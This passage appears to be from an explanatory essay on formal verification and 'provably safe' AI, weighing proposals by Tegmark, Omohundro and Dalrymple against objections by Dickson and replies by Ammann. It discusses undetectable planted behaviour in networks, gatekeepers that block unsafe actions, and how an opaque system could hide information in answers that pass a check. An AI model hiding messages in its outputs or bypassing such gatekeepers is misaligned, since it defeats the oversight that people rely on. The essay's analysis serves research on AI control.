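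Local robustness can't replace the missing definition, because it covers only small changes to labelled examples, and a photograph of a different person on a different street is not a small change. Allowing larger changes can make the property require wrong answers. A distant pedestrian may occupy only 50 pixels. If the property allows any 50 pixels to change, the network must still report the pedestrian after an edit has removed that person from the picture.

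"Does not deceive" is harder still, because deception depends on more than the text. If a model answers "The bridge is open" an hour after the bridge closed, the answer is false. Whether it is also a lie depends on what the model had stored about the bridge and why it gave that answer. Researchers have no agreed way to define either in terms of weights.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes similar difficulties with a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on facts about the world, so the verifier would need a detailed model of that world. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but checking this would require a reliable method for reading its beliefs. A measurable substitute, such as a count of forbidden words, may match people's judgement of harm in ordinary conversations,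 but a system trained to keep that count low can learn to give the same dangerous advice in other words.

Sometimes a property of the whole system is easier to define than a property of its parts. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, engineers can specify that a self-driving car must not hit anything, even though they can't define correct object detection. A proof that the car won't hit anything still has to assume something about how often, or how badly, the detector fails.

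Ordinary software has the same problem to a lesser degree. In The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026), Bogdan Vasilescu, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, says that people can't always specify what correct code is. The article gives the example of social media services, which have to handle the unpredictable behaviour of millions of users.

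### Planted behaviour

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a supplier can plant behaviour that no efficient test will find, at least in some networks. Dalrymple and colleagues mention this as one reason not to rely on testing alone.

It limits the search for unknown behaviour, but it doesn't weaken a sound proof of a stated property. If a verifier proves that a controller never outputs full throttle anywhere in a region of inputs, then no secret input in that region can make it do so. If such an input exists, there is no valid proof, and a sound verifier will probably run out of time. A cautious buyer can then reject the network, although the verifier may also run out of time on many networks that have no such input. The networks with rounding detectors described earlier are consistent with this, because the verifiers that wrongly passed them did not model the computer's arithmetic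 correctly.

The proof also does not rule out planted behaviour that violates no stated property. For example, a network that scores loan applications could satisfy the property that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score and still secretly favour certain applicants.

### The case for provably safe AI

Some researchers want to base AI safety on proofs despite these limits. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that proof is the only dependable way to control AI systems more capable than people, because even the most intelligent system can't do what is provably impossible. A proof also doesn't need a trusted author, because proofs are easy to check. A checker for the proof language Metamath takes only 300 lines of Python.

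They consider the inner workings of language models "far too messy" to verify directly, so they propose that AI systems turn what a network has learned into ordinary code with a proof. Secure hardware would run only code that has such a proof. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a small example. A tool extracted Python code from a network that had learned to add numbers, and a proof in Dafny then established that the code adds all numbers correctly. As with an extracted decision tree, the proof applies to the code and not to the network.

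Tegmark and Omohundro also appeal to Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof. Since computers have finitely many states, they conclude that a safety property without a proof must have a violation, which a hostile AI may find. This is correct for an exact description of a finite machine, because checking every state would itself be a proof. But such a proof could be too long for anyone to write down, so failing to find one doesn't show that an attack exists.

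Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, describe a broader family of methods. Each combines a mathematical model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm, so it need not be absolute. It can also allow for errors in the model. If the world model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a policy proved safe in the model for $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least

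$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this is 90 per cent for 100 steps but only 37 per cent for 1,000. Somebody also has to justify the value of $\varepsilon$ with evidence from observation.

They argue that testing gives weaker assurance than this. ChatGPT was tested for months before its release, yet users got around its safeguards within a day.

### Objections about models and specifications

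Doubts about this programme predate the proposals. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubted that anyone could prove a realistic general AI safe without an infeasible amount of computation.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects mainly to claims about the physical world. His first example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a verification tool to show that its landing software would not fail because of certain internal bugs, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave about 80 per cent of the risk.

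He then asks what a proof that a DNA sequence can't harm people would require. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell with two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require accurate starting data. A map of one millionth of a human brain filled 1.4 petabytes, so at that rate a whole brain would need about 1.4 million petabytes.

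Dickson's last objection is that, even with a valid proof about a machine, a buyer has to know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes, with no hidden defect or changed part. Users of an online chatbot can't check this at all.

In the discussion of Dickson's essay, Omohundro replies that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday events and engineers have reliable models built on them. Another participant answers that these models depend on measurements and on simplifications chosen for each task. For example, someone who knew only the basic equations could not in practice predict how water freezes under high pressure. So even if the laws are complete, they may be of little use to a verifier that has to compute their consequences.

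Engineers can prove that a program resists attack, because the specification describes that program's own behaviour. To prove that it never harms anything else, they would also have to describe every other system it might contact, including those systems' undiscovered bugs.

Omohundro also argues that the halting problem is no obstacle, because engineers can design systems to be verifiable. This is a good answer for new systems, but it doesn't help someone who receives a finished network or program and can't change it.

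### Proofs about a gatekeeper

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a world model need not be exact as long as it is a sound over-approximation. To screen DNA, she would reject any sequence that encodes a protein that could help a virus enter a human cell, rather than simulate a whole body. This would also block some useful gene therapies. The check is sound only if it covers every way in which a sequence can cause harm, and Dickson doubts that it does.

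Her strongest reply is that an opaque controller doesn't need to be verified if a small gatekeeper checks each action before it reaches the machine. Like the runtime check with a braking fallback described earlier, the gatekeeper allows an action only if a simple backup controller could still bring the machine to safety afterwards.

Suppose the car from the earlier braking rule, which needs 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, is travelling at that speed towards a stationary obstacle 40 metres away. An opaque network commands a constant speed for the next half second. That would leave 30 metres, which is enough to stop, so the gatekeeper allows it. Half a second later the network repeats the command. This time only 20 metres would remain, so the gatekeeper blocks it and the backup controller brakes. The car stops 5 metres from the obstacle.

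The proof involves only the braking rule, the backup and the gatekeeper. It holds for a network of any size, including one with planted behaviour, provided the network can't bypass the gatekeeper. It has to cover only one step ahead each time, which answers the objection that guarantees about the real world will cover only short periods. But the gatekeeper needs the correct distance. If that number comes from a camera network that has missed a pedestrian, the car may not brake, and the safety argument again depends on the undefined property "recognises a pedestrian".

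An opaque system could also hide information in answers that pass the check. A sorted list has only one correct form, so the system has no choice to exploit. If 1,024 delivery routes all satisfy the specification, its choice among them can carry 10 bits. Ammann therefore suggests proving that an answer is unique, or at least limiting how much choice remains.

She concedes that this approach is a poor fit for chatbots, because language is too open for anyone to specify what is safe, and sees better uses in electricity grids and supply chains. No quantity like the stopping distance defines safety for a chatbot. One commenter on her post asks how anyone could build a sound over-approximation of human psychology, which a gatekeeper would need to block manipulation. Another calls it "risible" to claim that useful over-approximations are feasible at all. The cruise-control and aircraft proofs show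 that they are feasible for simple machines, but no comparable example exists for human behaviour.

The two sides agree far more about software. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports using AI to write verified software, but denies that it can replace other work on AI safety. In 2024, Omohundro expected AI systems to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs. The proofs about compiled libraries and Signal support this expectation. Dickson doubted that AI would soon help as much with physical models and specifications. These projects don't refute him, since people reviewed every specification for Signal and neither project had to model human behaviour.

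Clark Barrett, who helped develop Reluplex and co-wrote the 2024 proposal, now runs a company that verifies software with AI. In a late 2026 New York Times report by Cade Metz, he says that AI's recent successes in mathematics allow software to be verified in ways that were impossible before. He has a commercial interest in this claim, but the projects of 2026 give it some support. Metz adds that the designers of an application can't foresee everything that will go wrong once people start using it.
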